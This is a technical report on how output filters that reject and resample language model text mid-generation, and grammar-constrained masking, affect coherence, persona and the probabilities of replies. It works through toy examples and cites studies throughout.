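# Rejecting and Resampling Language Model Output Mid-Generation: Effects on Coherence, Persona and Text Distribution

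## How a filter interrupts a reply and what can happen next

Some chat services check a language model's reply while the model is still writing it. If the reply fails the check, the service cuts it off and may then have the model rewrite all of it or just the last part. Operators usually do this to keep dangerous instructions or abuse off the user's screen. The side effects on the text depend on how the model writes, producing one small piece at a time and computing each piece from everything before it.

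### How a chat model writes

A language model generates text in tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. According to Barolo's *From Tokens To Agents* (2026), a typical vocabulary contains 50,000 to 200,000 tokens. Given some text, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. The software draws one token at random using these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it draws a special end marker or the reply reaches a length limit.

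*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (2026) works through one generation step with a toy vocabulary of three words. After "The dog chased", the scores are 2.0 for "cat", 1.0 for "ball" and 0.1 for "car". Raising *e* to each score and dividing by the total gives probabilities of 0.659, 0.242 and 0.099, so about one run in three continues with "ball" or "car". Resampling can work only because of this randomness. If a filter rejects one draw, the next may be different and pass.

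Operators adjust how tokens are drawn even without a filter. A setting called temperature divides the scores before they are converted to probabilities, so a temperature of 0.5 raises "cat" to about 0.86 and a temperature of 2 lowers it to about 0.50. Many systems also cut off unlikely tokens by nucleus sampling. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) describes this as keeping the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least a chosen share. With a share of 0.9, the toy model would keep "cat" and "ball" and never write "car". In most services, the base distribution, meaning the probabilities the model gives to replies when no filter intervenes, is therefore already trimmed.

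At each turn of a chat, the service normally feeds the model the whole transcript, including the model's own earlier replies, so whatever a filter leaves in the transcript becomes input for the next reply. In *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026) looked for the effects of feeding replies back in real conversations that had no filter. A judge model found errors or habits carried over from an earlier reply in 104 of 729 replies by GPT-5.2. In one example, a user asked for code that used one data-analysis method and later asked for a different method, but the new code included a setting that belonged only to the old one.

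The team then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, and every carried-over error in the three most common categories disappeared. This is a slightly weak test, because a random encyclopedia passage contains little that could carry over. One run is more relevant to filtered chat. In it, GPT-5.2 apologised for the "unrelated garbage text" in its earlier replies, although it had not written that text. A model can evidently treat any text in the assistant's turns as its own, which would include a patched reply or one from a different model.

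### Where the filter acts

A filter is any rule, classifier or score that accepts or rejects a full or partial output. It can be a list of banned words or a second language model trained to recognise harmful text. It can wrongly accept a bad output (a filter miss) or reject an acceptable one (a false alarm).

The filter can run after every token, after every sentence or once on the finished reply. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Checking after every token can stop a reply earliest, but a 500-token reply then needs 500 checks, most of them on unfinished sentences. Checking the finished reply takes one call and gives the filter the full context, but by then the model has already written the whole reply. The operator must also choose between showing the text as it appears and withdrawing it afterwards, when the user may have read it, or holding everything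 back and making the user wait (Li, Sheng and colleagues, 2025, *From Judgment to Interference*).

SentGuard checks whole sentences and uses a hidden buffer to reduce the problem. While the filter checks one sentence, the model writes the next one hidden from the user, and the service releases only sentences that have passed. Buffers matter a good deal for resampling because a service can replace hidden text without the user noticing, whereas the user can see changes to text already on the screen.

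Early checks work from less evidence. A token-level filter such as the one in *FreoStream* (2026), which can only continue or block, has to judge each token without the ones that follow it. Across five benchmarks, SentGuard caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe replies at some point. Filters built for finished replies can do far worse on fragments. On Yu and colleagues' own test set, Meta's LlamaGuard 3 raised a false alarm somewhere in 59% of safe replies. Part of the reason is that every extra check is another opportunity for a false alarm. Li and colleagues reduce the risk by stopping a reply only after their monitor has flagged a set number of tokens. If the service resamples after a rejection, each false alarm means rewriting a safe reply.

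### Five responses to a rejection

Suppose a school runs a catering assistant with a filter that blocks any mention of nuts, and a parent asks for a cake recipe. The model has written: "Here is a carrot cake with plenty of crunch. Grate three carrots into the batter. Fold in a cup of chopped walnuts". The filter rejects the text at the word "walnuts".

The service can **stop**, which leaves the model's output unaltered but incomplete. The parent then has two sentences of a recipe and no baking time. Anthropic's developer guide *Streaming refusals* describes a version of this in which the developer's program receives the partial text with a refusal flag but no explanatory message, so the developer has to write one.

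Under **whole-reply rejection**, the service discards the entire reply and samples new ones until one passes the filter. The new reply may be very different from the first, but no rejected text remains for it to contradict. The computation required depends on the acceptance rate, the probability that a sample from the model passes the filter. At an acceptance rate of one in ten, the model generates ten full replies on average for each one delivered. *Backtracking for Safety* (2025) calls it wasteful to discard pages of output over a single toxic phrase, and *Reinforcement Learning with Backtracking Feedback* (2026) makes the same criticism about faults that appear late in a reply.

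**Rewinding** deletes the output back to an earlier position and generates again from there. *C-SafeGen* (Kang, Chen and Li, 2026) goes back to the last point where the model gave a high probability to a full stop, a line break or a similar marker. If the replacements keep failing, it adds random noise to the model's cached calculations so that later attempts come out differently. In the cake recipe, the service might keep the first two sentences and get "Fold in a cup of raisins" as the third. The splice point, where kept text meets new text, falls after "batter". The kept text leads the reader to expect a crunch, which raisins do not supply. The model might well produce toasted seeds instead, because the mention of a crunch is part of its input for the new sentence. Experiments would be needed to measure how often the replacement fits.

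Rewinding also removes everything after the fault, because an ordinary chat model writes left to right and cannot insert text in the middle, as *Answering While You Type* (2026) points out in a different setting. If the filter had run only on a finished ten-sentence recipe, replacing the walnuts in sentence three would have meant discarding the seven sentences after it as well. This report uses "prefix rejection" for sampling that keeps an accepted prefix (the part of the reply generated so far) and redraws only what follows, to distinguish it from rejecting the whole reply.

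**Masking** sets the probability of forbidden next tokens to zero and rescales the rest before the model draws a token. If a rule bans "ball" in the toy example, the probability of "cat" rises from 0.659 to 0.87 and that of "car" from 0.099 to 0.13. In the recipe, the text "Fold in a cup of chopped" stays, but the model can't choose a nut word next and might write "dates" instead. Redrawing single tokens has much the same effect. In *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding*, Einbinder, Davidov and colleagues (2026) draw a batch of candidates for each token and take the first that their filter accepts. This gives the same probabilities as masking every token the filter would reject, except when the filter rejects the whole batch. In that case, their method takes the candidate with the best safety score.

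Finally, the service can **hand over** to a fallback model, a second model that answers after the first one's output has stopped. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* describes how to send a refused request to another Claude model. Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, accepts up to three fallback models and tries them in order. If they all decline, it returns the final refusal. The parent in the example gets a complete recipe in another model's style. If a service instead gave the second model the unfinished carrot cake recipe to complete, the text before and after the splice point would come from different models.

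### How much text to keep, and whether to show the model its mistake

Two design choices apply to these responses. The first is how much of the old text the service keeps. Keeping more saves work and disturbs the reader less, but the replacement then has to fit with more text. The kept text can also lead the model to repeat the fault. For example, if the filter rejects "walnuts" after "Fold in a cup of chopped", the model is quite likely to write "pecans" instead.

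*CARE* (Hu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that hides the latest 40 tokens from the user, deletes them when a guard model flags the reply and generates them again, up to five times. With no intervention, 12.28% of replies to a set of safety test prompts were harmful. Deletion and ordinary resampling reduced this to 10.06%, a modest gain for up to five attempts. The kept text may have steered the model back to harmful content. But the user's request would also do this, and it stays in the input however far the service rewinds, so the comparison cannot separate the two causes.

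The other choice is whether the rejected text stays in the model's input. Plain rewinding removes it, so the model makes its next attempt without seeing it. Hu and colleagues also tried showing the model its flagged reply. They asked it for a brief self-criticism beginning "...oh I'm sorry, I just realized", placed that criticism in the reply and let the model continue from there.

| After a rejection | Harmful replies | Quality score |
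|---|---|---|
| Resample, rejected text erased | 10.06% | 58.34 |
| Insert the apology phrase only | 6.09% | 55.24 |
| Show the rejected text and ask for self-criticism, no set phrase | 5.79% | 54.72 |
| Show the rejected text, ask for self-criticism, set phrase | 4.53% | 55.95 |

The fixed phrase alone produced most of the improvement, and it requires no access to the rejected text. Putting a change of direction into the reply seems to help, and letting the model see the mistake helps further. The deletion is invisible to the user, as Hu and colleagues say of the whole process, but the apology is not, because it fills the buffer that is shown on screen. The apology then stays in the transcript for every later turn.

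A service that only stops the reply must also make this choice. Anthropic tells developers to remove or rephrase the turn that triggered a refusal, or clear the history, before the conversation resumes, and warns that refusals will otherwise continue.

### Coherence, persona and distribution

Coherence within a turn means that the parts of one reply fit together, without contradiction, repetition or a broken sentence at the splice point. Researchers mostly assess it with a general quality score from a judge model. In CARE, GPT-4o compared each of the filtered system's replies with one GPT-4o had written, and the quality score is the share of comparisons the filtered system won. The judge's instructions cover accuracy, relevance, concision and creativity together, so a system can score well despite clumsy joins. Kang and colleagues measured safety and running time but not coherence.

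Coherence across turns is how well a reply fits the conversation before it. Huang and colleagues had GPT-5 compare pairs of replies on quality and on whether they followed the earlier conversation. They report that its judgments agreed with those of human annotators at least 90% of the time. They also found that 36.4% of later user messages needed no earlier context. A bad splice may therefore often do no further harm, because the next question does not depend on it.

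Persona consistency means that the model keeps the same character, including its tone, its stated views and what it tells users about itself. Researchers commonly test it by having a judge compare replies with a written description of the persona, or by asking the same question at different points in a conversation and comparing the answers. A coherent reply can still have an inconsistent persona, for instance when a breezy catering assistant turns formal halfway through a recipe.

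The text distribution assigns a probability to every possible reply. One measure of how far filtering moves it from the base distribution is total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same set of outcomes. Banning "ball" in the toy example moves the next-token distribution by 0.242, the probability that "ball" had before the ban. There are far too many possible whole replies to calculate this distance for them, so Einbinder and colleagues convert each filtered reply and its unfiltered counterpart into vectors that represent meaning and measure the angle between them. This method detects a change of subject better than a change of tone. Two unfiltered replies to the same prompt also differ, so similarity scores should be compared against that ordinary variation.

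Direct evidence on these outcomes comes from experiments in which a filter rejects part of a chat reply and the system generates a replacement. Hu, Kang and Einbinder and their colleagues ran such experiments, but they scored only single replies to prompts from safety test sets. Huang and colleagues studied real conversations over many turns, with edited histories but no filter. Other evidence comes from similar procedures, such as forcing a model to write valid computer code or searching among partial replies for the one with the best score. The mathematics of rejection carries over whenever the sampling rule is the same. Findings about quality carry over less reliably, because a harmful request makes each new attempt likely to resemble the text the filter just rejected, while a rule about closing brackets has no such effect.

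## What rejection does to the probabilities of replies

When a service rejects some replies and draws again, the replies that pass become more common, and the sampling rule determines by how much. The calculation doesn't depend on what the text is about, so results proved for computer code or strings of digits also hold for chat. These results assume that every attempt is an independent draw from the same base distribution. A service breaks that assumption if it adds noise after repeated failures or inserts an apology before the model continues, because either one changes the distribution.

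### Rejecting whole replies

Call the acceptance rate *a*, and take one particular reply that the filter accepts. The first attempt produces it with probability p(reply). A second attempt happens only if the first fails, which has probability 1 − *a*, so it adds (1 − *a*) × p(reply). The third adds (1 − *a*)² × p(reply), and so on without end. The series adds up to

p(reply | accepted) = p(reply) / *a*

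Rejecting whole replies and resampling, with no limit on attempts, samples exactly from the conditional distribution, which is the base distribution with the rejected replies removed and the probabilities of the rest scaled up to add to one. If a reply from the base distribution is accepted with probability *a*, this takes 1/*a* attempts on average.

Rejection multiplies the probability of every accepted reply by the same factor, including unwanted replies that the filter fails to catch, so the relative odds of any two accepted replies stay the same. In an example from *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024), a model is 100 times more likely to write that potatoes were first cultivated in South America than in Africa. If the filter accepts both sentences, the first is still 100 times more likely after filtering.

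The factor also determines the distance from the base distribution. KL divergence is the average, over the system's replies, of the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's probability under the system and its probability under the base model. Here that ratio is always 1/*a*, where *a* is the acceptance rate, so the divergence is −ln(*a*). This is 0.69 nats (units of the natural logarithm) at an acceptance rate of one half, 2.30 at one in ten and 6.91 at one in a thousand.

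By this measure, no method that obeys the filter stays closer to the base model than whole-reply rejection. Kim and colleagues prove that if all of a system's outputs pass the filter, its divergence from the base model is −ln(*a*) plus its divergence from the conditional distribution. The filter makes the first term unavoidable, while the second depends on the sampling method and is zero for whole-reply rejection.

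Exact sampling can still change the character of the text. *Approximately Aligned Decoding* (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024) considers a model with a roughly constant chance of error at every token. If that chance is 1%, a 200-token reply passes about 13% of the time and a 500-token reply about 0.7% of the time. Rejecting whole replies would therefore multiply the odds of the shorter reply over the longer one by about 20. It would also take about 150 attempts to get each 500-token reply, which is the main reason to look for a method that needs less computation.

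### Survival probability

To sample directly from the conditional distribution, a model writing one token at a time would need next-token probabilities that depend on the survival probability, h(prefix). This is the probability that the model, continuing from the prefix with no filter, produces a reply that would be accepted. It equals the acceptance rate for an empty prefix, and for a finished reply it is 1 if the reply is accepted and 0 if it is rejected.

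Bayes' rule gives the probability of a token, given the prefix and given that the finished reply will pass:

p(token | prefix, accepted) = p(token | prefix) × h(prefix + token) / h(prefix)

The correct rule makes a token more likely if it improves the reply's chance of passing and less likely if it harms that chance. This rule is called a Doob h-transform, and Alpay and Senturk (2026) prove it for constrained text generation in *Attention Meets Reachability*. When the rule is multiplied over a whole reply, each h in a numerator cancels with the same h in the next denominator, leaving 1 divided by the acceptance rate. This confirms the rule, because rejection multiplies the probability of each accepted reply by the same factor.

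Conditioning on a reply that contains no banned word changes the probabilities of words long before the banned one would appear. In an example from Kim and colleagues, the banned word is "malaria". The conditional distribution makes the first words of a sentence about mosquitoes and rising risk less likely, because so many such sentences end in "malaria". A system that acts only when "malaria" is the next token doesn't change the probabilities of those first words.

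Applying the rule directly would require calculating h, which is a sum over every possible continuation. Nie, Meng and colleagues (2026) prove in *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* that, for general grammars, calculating h exactly is #P-hard (among the hardest counting problems), even if the language model ignores context. Whole-reply rejection avoids this calculation by discarding an opening every time its continuation fails, so that each opening survives in proportion to its h.

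### What masking and prefix rejection leave out

Masking multiplies the probability of every allowed token by the same factor, even though some of those tokens almost always lead to disallowed text later and others never do. Nie and colleagues describe this as setting h to one for every allowed token.

*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through a small example. A model writes five binary digits, each equally likely to be 0 or 1, so every string has probability 1/32. A rule permits only 00000 and the 16 strings that begin with 1. The conditional distribution gives each of these 17 strings a probability of 1/17.

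Under masking, the first digit is 0 half the time, because both digits are still allowed. After a 0, the mask permits only more 0s, so the model has to write 00000. That string gets probability 1/2, which is 8.5 times its correct probability, and the other 16 allowed strings share the remaining half. The h-transform corrects the first step by weighting each digit by h, the chance that the finished string will be allowed. This chance is 1/16 after a 0, since four more 0s must follow, and 1 after a 1, since every such string is allowed. Before the first digit, h is 17/32, so the correct probability of an initial 0 is 1/2 × (1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17.

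*Fast Controlled Generation from Language Models with Adaptive Weighted Rejection Sampling* (Lipkin, LeBrun and colleagues, 2025) gives a general formula for the error. At each step, the mask leaves a share of the probability in place. The probability of a text under masking is its base probability divided by the product of those shares. For 00000, the shares are 1 and then 1/2 four times, so masking raises the string's probability from 1/32 to 1/2. The increase is largest for texts where the mask removes much of the probability at many steps.

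The correct rule can reverse the model's preference. In another example from Lipkin and colleagues, the model starts with "a" 90% of the time and "b" 10% of the time, but only 1% of continuations pass after "a", against 99% after "b". The conditional distribution therefore starts with "b" 92% of the time, while masking still starts with "a" 90% of the time.

Prefix rejection has the same defect on a larger scale. With unlimited retries, a kept prefix appears as often as in unfiltered text, even if its continuations are usually rejected. Each accepted reply has probability p(reply) / h(prefix), where h(prefix) is the chance that a continuation of that prefix is accepted. The conditional distribution would give it p(reply) / *a*, where *a* is the chance that an unfiltered reply is accepted. Prefixes whose continuations are accepted less often than average are therefore too common.

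Suppose the school catering assistant, which may not mention nuts, opens half its recipes with "This carrot cake is soft and plain" and half with "This carrot cake has plenty of crunch". The filter passes 90% of continuations after the soft opening and 10% after the crunchy one, so the overall acceptance rate is 50%.

| | Soft opening | Crunchy opening | KL divergence from base |
|---|---|---|---|
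| No filter | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Whole-reply rejection | 90% | 10% | 0.69 nats |
| Prefix rejection | 50% | 50% | 1.20 nats |

Prefix rejection (the last row) keeps the model's 50:50 split between openings, but over the whole reply it diverges from the model more than the rule requires. It produces accepted soft recipes 1.11 times as often as the unfiltered model does and accepted crunchy recipes ten times as often. Averaging the logarithms of these ratios gives a divergence of ½ ln(1.11) + ½ ln(10), or 1.20 nats. By Kim and colleagues' result, the rule itself accounts for 0.69 nats of this, and keeping the opening adds the other 0.51.

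Total variation distance is 0.5 for both methods, because both move the same rejected half of the probability to accepted replies. KL divergence is larger for prefix rejection because that method moves most of this probability to a small group of replies that were rare to begin with.

Prefix rejection takes more attempts here than whole-reply rejection. It needs an average of ten continuations after the crunchy opening and 1.11 after the soft one, or 5.6 overall, while whole-reply rejection needs two full replies. Prefix rejection saves work in long replies with many independent chances of error. If every token has a 1% chance of failing, redrawing only the failed tokens takes about 505 token draws for a 500-token reply, instead of about 150 complete replies. If the length is fixed and the chance of failure is the same whatever the text, h is equal for all allowed tokens and redrawing only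 the failed tokens is also exact.

In general, masking gives the right next-token probabilities only when every allowed token has the same survival probability. When survival probabilities differ, Alpay and Senturk show that the KL divergence between the masked and correct distributions for a single choice is at most the logarithm of the ratio of the highest survival probability to the lowest. If survival ranges from 0.90 to 0.95, the bound is 0.05 nats. For the two cake openings it is 2.20 nats, well above the actual 0.51. Small errors can accumulate over hundreds of tokens, and Nie and colleagues measured a total variation distance of 0.996 between masked and correct sampling on strings of balanced brackets.

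A filter that predicts the final outcome does not solve the problem by itself. At each token, Einbinder and colleagues use a classifier to estimate h, the probability that the finished reply will be safe, and then compare the estimate with a threshold. With a threshold of 0.5, tokens with estimates of 0.95 and 0.55 would both pass and keep their relative probabilities, although the h-transform would favour the first by a factor of 1.7.

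Filtering a chat turn by turn is also a form of prefix rejection. Even if the service redraws each rejected reply in full, it keeps the earlier turns, which the user has already read. Later rejections therefore don't lower the probability of an early reply, even one that tends to lead the conversation towards rejected material.

### Why a kept opening can lead to an abrupt turn

If a model has written "This carrot cake has plenty of crunch", it might mention nuts next nine times out of ten. Prefix rejection discards those continuations and keeps one from the remaining tenth, so each accepted continuation follows that opening ten times as often as it would without rejection. The model chose the opening as if it could mention nuts later, but the rest of the recipe must leave them out.

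A reader probably forms much the same expectation from the opening as the model does, and may notice when the text departs from it. Some unlikely continuations, such as toasted seeds, still read well. Whole-reply rejection also produces these recipes, with the same continuations in the same proportions, but they make up one recipe in ten, compared with one in two under prefix rejection. Prefix rejection therefore produces more recipes whose openings lead toward text the filter rejects.

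Lew, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Steering of Large Language Models using Probabilistic Programs*, show the effect in real model output. They asked for a continuation of "The Fed says" with no word longer than five letters. Masking produced "the cost of a 30-yr fixed mortg", which followed the rule until the model had started "mortgage" and could not finish it. A sampler that approximated the conditional distribution instead produced text about buying debt, which can be discussed in short words. These few samples illustrate the mechanism but cannot show how often it spoils a text.

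Masking distorts probabilities most when the banned continuation is most likely. Melcer and colleagues use a toy model that writes two letters, each A or B with equal probability, and ban AA. The three remaining pairs should have probability 1/3 each, but masking gives AB 1/2 because B is the only letter allowed after A. If the model instead wrote B after A with a probability of only 0.0001, masking would still produce AB half the time. The conditional distribution would give AB a probability of about 0.0001, so masking would produce it roughly 5,000 times too often.

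### Why average loss can hide a strong filter

Researchers often check whether an intervention has damaged a language model by measuring its loss per token on text that people wrote. This loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gives the text, divided by the number of tokens, and perplexity is *e* raised to the loss. *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (Welbl, Glaese and colleagues, 2021) proves that filtering can change this loss only slightly on long texts, however biased the filter is.

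The proof uses a filter that always accepts a text with a good score and accepts any other text with a small probability ε. If p(text) is the model's probability of writing a text, c(text) is the chance of accepting it, and Z is the average of that chance over everything the model writes, the filtered system produces the text with probability p(text) × c(text) / Z. Since c is at least ε and Z is at most one, that probability is at least ε × p(text). Taking logarithms and dividing by the length *n* shows that the loss per token rises by at most −ln(ε)/*n*.

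Here ε is the lowest chance of acceptance for any single text, not the overall acceptance rate. A filter that never accepts certain texts has an ε of zero, even if it accepts half of all replies. The bound then places no limit on the loss, which is infinite for the banned texts. On texts that the filter always accepts, the loss falls slightly, because dividing by Z raises their probability.

If ε is one in a hundred million, −ln(ε) is 18.4, so the loss can rise by at most 0.037 nats per token over a 500-token document. Welbl and colleagues' unfiltered model had a loss of 2.40 on ordinary web text, so that increase would raise its perplexity from 11.0 to 11.4. Raising ε to one in ten thousand only halves the bound. On a 20-token text, the filter with the smaller ε could add as much as 0.92 nats per token.

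Welbl and colleagues describe a hypothetical filter that flags every text mentioning female actors. With ε at one in a hundred million, such texts would almost never appear in the system's output. Yet the loss on a 500-token article about an actress would rise by no more than 0.037 per token, because the filter penalizes each document only once and the penalty is averaged over all its tokens. The team also tested a filter that kept the least toxic of four samples. With this filter, the loss on short passages about men, women and four American ethnic groups rose by at most 0.09 to 0.13. They warn that such small, similar increases are not evidence that a filter treats the groups alike.

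*Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) traces a related failure to the same averaging. Its experiments used Google's Gemma 3 4B and a small model trained to copy strings to compare a string of zeros with one that ended in a 1. As the strings grew longer, their log-perplexities moved closer together, even though they still differed by one digit.

Average log probability per token is equally poor at revealing a bad splice. After the crunchy opening, prefix rejection produces each accepted continuation with ten times the probability the base model gives it, a difference of 2.30 nats. Averaged over a 500-token recipe, that is less than 0.005 nats per token. Abrupt turns are easier to find by examining the tokens just after the splice point.

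### Retry limits and least-bad replies

All the exact results for whole-reply rejection assume that the service can retry without limit, but real acceptance rates can be low enough to make this impractical. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) reports a task in which only 2 of 500 outputs from Llama 3.1 8B obeyed the required grammar. At that rate, a service would need 250 attempts on average, and 100 attempts would all fail about two-thirds of the time. *Constrained Adaptive Rejection Sampling* (2025) describes software-testing tasks in which an adaptive form of rejection sampling was still rejecting more than 99% of its draws after 1,000 samples. Chat filters normally reject far less than this, but a harmful request can make the acceptance rate very low for that conversation.

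Operators limit the number of attempts to K. As *Efficient and Asymptotically Unbiased Constrained Decoding for Large Language Models* (2025) shows, a reply accepted within the limit still follows the conditional distribution exactly. But if each attempt is accepted with probability *a*, all K attempts fail with probability (1 − *a*)^K, and the service must then return something else. At an acceptance rate of one half, four attempts all fail 6% of the time. At one in ten, they all fail 66% of the time, and the operator would have to allow 44 attempts to bring this below 1%.

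When every candidate is rejected, some systems return the least bad one. Welbl and colleagues drew up to four samples and, if none passed, used the one with the lowest toxicity score. *Can Language Models Learn to Reject Their Own Bad Reasoning Steps?* (2026) applies a similar rule to each step of a chain of reasoning and limits the total number of rejections per task. Once the system reaches that limit, it keeps every later step, so the end of a long answer can go unfiltered.

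With a least-bad fallback, delivered text is no longer guaranteed to have passed the filter. The fallback also depends on the filter's exact scores, whereas plain rejection uses only pass or fail. Choosing the top scorer from a fixed number of draws is called best-of-n sampling. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) notes that many papers also call this "rejection sampling", although it can produce a different distribution. The exactness result therefore does not apply to every method called rejection sampling.

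The limit on attempts restricts how much the distribution can change. If the service returns one of K independent full replies, no reply can become more than K times as common, since it has only K chances to appear. The KL divergence from the base model is therefore at most ln(K), or 1.39 nats for four attempts. Unlimited rejection at the 0.4% acceptance rate above would make every accepted output 250 times as common. The capped system stays closer to the base model partly because it delivers text that the filter rejected.

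With a retry limit, prefix rejection delivers many more failed replies than whole-reply rejection does. If the catering assistant gets four attempts and delivers the least bad one when all of them fail, 6% of delivered recipes fail the filter under whole-reply rejection. If the service instead keeps the opening and resamples only the continuation, all four continuations fail in 66% of crunchy recipes and almost no soft ones, so 33% of all delivered recipes fail.

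If the service shows a refusal instead of the least-bad recipe, whole-reply rejection keeps its 90:10 split among the recipes it delivers. Under prefix rejection, the retry limit removes many of the crunchy openings that would have led to acceptable recipes with unlimited retries, and the delivered recipes split 74:26. With only one attempt per recipe, the split would be exactly 90:10, but half of all requests would end in a refusal.

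## How constrained decoding distorts text and how that is corrected

Constrained decoding forces a model's output to fit a fixed format. Developers use it when another program has to read the output, for example as JSON (a common data format), a database query or code that must compile. The usual method, called masking, relies on a grammar that defines which strings are legal. A parser tracks where the text so far stands in the grammar, and the software bans every next token that would make a legal string impossible. Because this rule is exact, researchers can measure how masking changes text without having to account for filter misses and false alarms.

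Masking is popular because it barely slows generation. The method in *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) produces Java, Go, Python and JSON at close to the speed of unconstrained generation, so any correction has to compete with masking that is already fast.

### How a mask leads to the wrong word

*AdapTrack* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2025) traces one error token by token. A programmer using version 2.0 of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, wants to compute the rank of a matrix, and the model has to name the right function. The model gives the highest probability, 57%, to `matrix_rank`, but that name works only in older versions. The second most likely name, at 19%, is `linalg.matrix_rank`, the current name for the same function. The model gives only 0.2% to `matrix_power`, which does something else.

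The model writes these names in pieces. The mask allows "matrix" as the first piece, because several legal names begin that way, and the model chooses it 60% of the time. After "matrix_", the model gives 99.6% of its probability to "rank". The mask bans "rank" and scales up the remaining 0.4%, most of which goes to "power". The masked system therefore writes `matrix_power` 58% of the time and the correct function, `linalg.matrix_rank`, 20% of the time. Masking turns odds of about 96 to 1 for the correct function into odds of almost 3 to 1 for the wrong one.

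The output is perfectly legal, so the check that caused the error can't detect it.

### How large the distortion is

In *Grammar-Aligned Decoding*, Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) showed that masking distorts a model's distribution and proposed a way to recover the conditional distribution that rejecting whole replies would produce. Later papers reuse their test problems, in which a model writes short string-handling programs, formulas about binary numbers, or parse trees for English sentences.

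The distortion varies widely between grammars. Özgü and colleagues tested Mistral 7B on 14 grammars for binary-number formulas and found KL divergences between the conditional and masked distributions of 0.006 to 0.522 nats, with a mean of 0.165. Nie and colleagues tested Qwen3-8B on JSON formats with 3 to 24 legal strings and found total variation distances of 0.17 to 0.68. They also found a distance of 0.996 for balanced brackets, an extreme case in which the unconstrained model had only about a one in ten million chance of writing a legal string.

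Masking can also change the length and shape of the output. In a version of the bracket test with a toy language model, masked strings averaged 5.85 symbols, compared with 2.77 under the conditional distribution, and their brackets were more deeply nested. The mask allows an opening bracket whenever there is room to close it, however unlikely the model is to do so.

Li, Li and colleagues measured how this affects accuracy by comparing masking with their correction, AdapTrack, which can go back and replace earlier tokens. They built a test from 419 functions in TensorFlow, another machine-learning library, whose names gained a longer prefix in version 2. They also collected 1,000 files from GitHub that use such functions, and ran two standard programming benchmarks with a type checker as the constraint. The table shows the share of correct first answers from Qwen2.5 Coder 7B when it always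 took the most likely token.

| Task | Unconstrained | Masking | AdapTrack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Function names, old version | 61.6% | 66.1% | 80.2% |
| Function names, new version | 7.2% | 18.4% | 54.9% |
| Function names in real code | 21.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| HumanEval (programming) | 65.4% | 64.2% | 69.2% |
| MBPP (programming) | 66.9% | 66.7% | 70.8% |

The second row is close to a worst case, because the team chose functions whose old names the model would favour and gave the version number to the constraint but not to the model. The last two rows better represent ordinary programming. In those rows, masking did slightly worse than no constraint, and AdapTrack scored about four points higher than both.

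Errors in the constraint itself also make output worse. With another model, StarCoder2 7B, unconstrained output solved 56.7% of the MBPP problems, masked output 52.1% and AdapTrack's output 54.4%. Li, Li and colleagues attribute the drop to the type checker rejecting valid programs, since a program that passes its tests should also pass the constraint. AdapTrack corrects the probabilities, but it could not bring back programs the checker had banned.

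Choosing the likeliest legal token at each step often misses a better legal answer whose first token is less likely. *GrammarRL* (Tuccio, Furnari and colleagues, 2026) compared this method with beam search, which keeps several partial outputs and looks for the one with the highest overall probability. Llama models had to list the people, places and organisations in a text, using a fixed JSON format. With the 8-billion-parameter model, beam search raised the F1 score (a combined measure of missed and false entries) from 0.752 to 0.857.

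### Endless repetition

A mask sometimes leads the model into output that it never finishes. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) had Qwen2.5-32B-Coder write video game scripts in a restricted version of the Lua programming language. Their constraint covered variable names and types as well as grammar, and it gave the highest success rate of the methods they tested. The remaining failures were all outputs that had not ended after 1,500 tokens, typically because the model was repeating itself.

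In one case, the model finished a calculation but left out the required semicolon, then tried to start a comment with two slashes. The language has no comments, but the mask accepted the first slash as a division sign, so the calculation had to continue. On later lines, the model tried Lua's comment marker, two dashes. The mask allowed only one dash, as a minus sign, and the script turned into an endless series of subtractions.

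In another case, the mask blocked the model's most likely continuation after "return", so the model wrote "return true and", which was legal but pointless. Once that phrase was part of its input, the model copied the pattern, nested another copy inside it and continued until it reached the limit.

JSON tools have similar faults. Li, Rahili and Zhao cite user reports of endless blank space from Outlines, a widely used masking library, and of related problems in Ollama and OpenAI's JSON mode. JSON allows blank space between the parts of a file, so a mask does not block it. The Outlines developers responded by allowing only a single space, but other kinds of repetition remained possible. The reports show that the fault occurs in real products but give no failure rate. Penalizing repeated tokens can break some loops, but it does not fix the distorted probabilities that lead to them.

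### Learning from dead ends

All the corrections try to account for survival probability, which here means the chance that a prefix leads to a legal output. Park and colleagues' method, ASAp (Adaptive Sampling with Approximate Expected Futures), estimates it from past samples. ASAp begins by assuming that every legal prefix survives, so it samples the first output with ordinary masking. As it writes, it records the probability that the mask removes at each step, lowers the estimated survival of every prefix leading to that step, and uses the new estimates for the next output. If the first attempt at the PyTorch problem gives `matrix_power`, the second will start with "matrix" only about 0.55% of the time.

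The estimates become exact in the limit, and Park and colleagues found that the model often assigned a higher probability to ASAp's outputs than to masked ones. But ASAp can need thousands of samples before it starts to converge, according to *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy*, a follow-up with several of the same authors. On a database-testing task in that paper, 100 ASAp outputs were further from the conditional distribution than masked outputs were.

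Melcer and colleagues explain that ASAp can correct for an error only after encountering it, and the number of possible errors grows exponentially with length. Its early estimates can also be misleading, because a branch that ASAp has never visited keeps a survival estimate of 100%. Probability therefore moves from branches with known errors to unvisited branches that may be worse.

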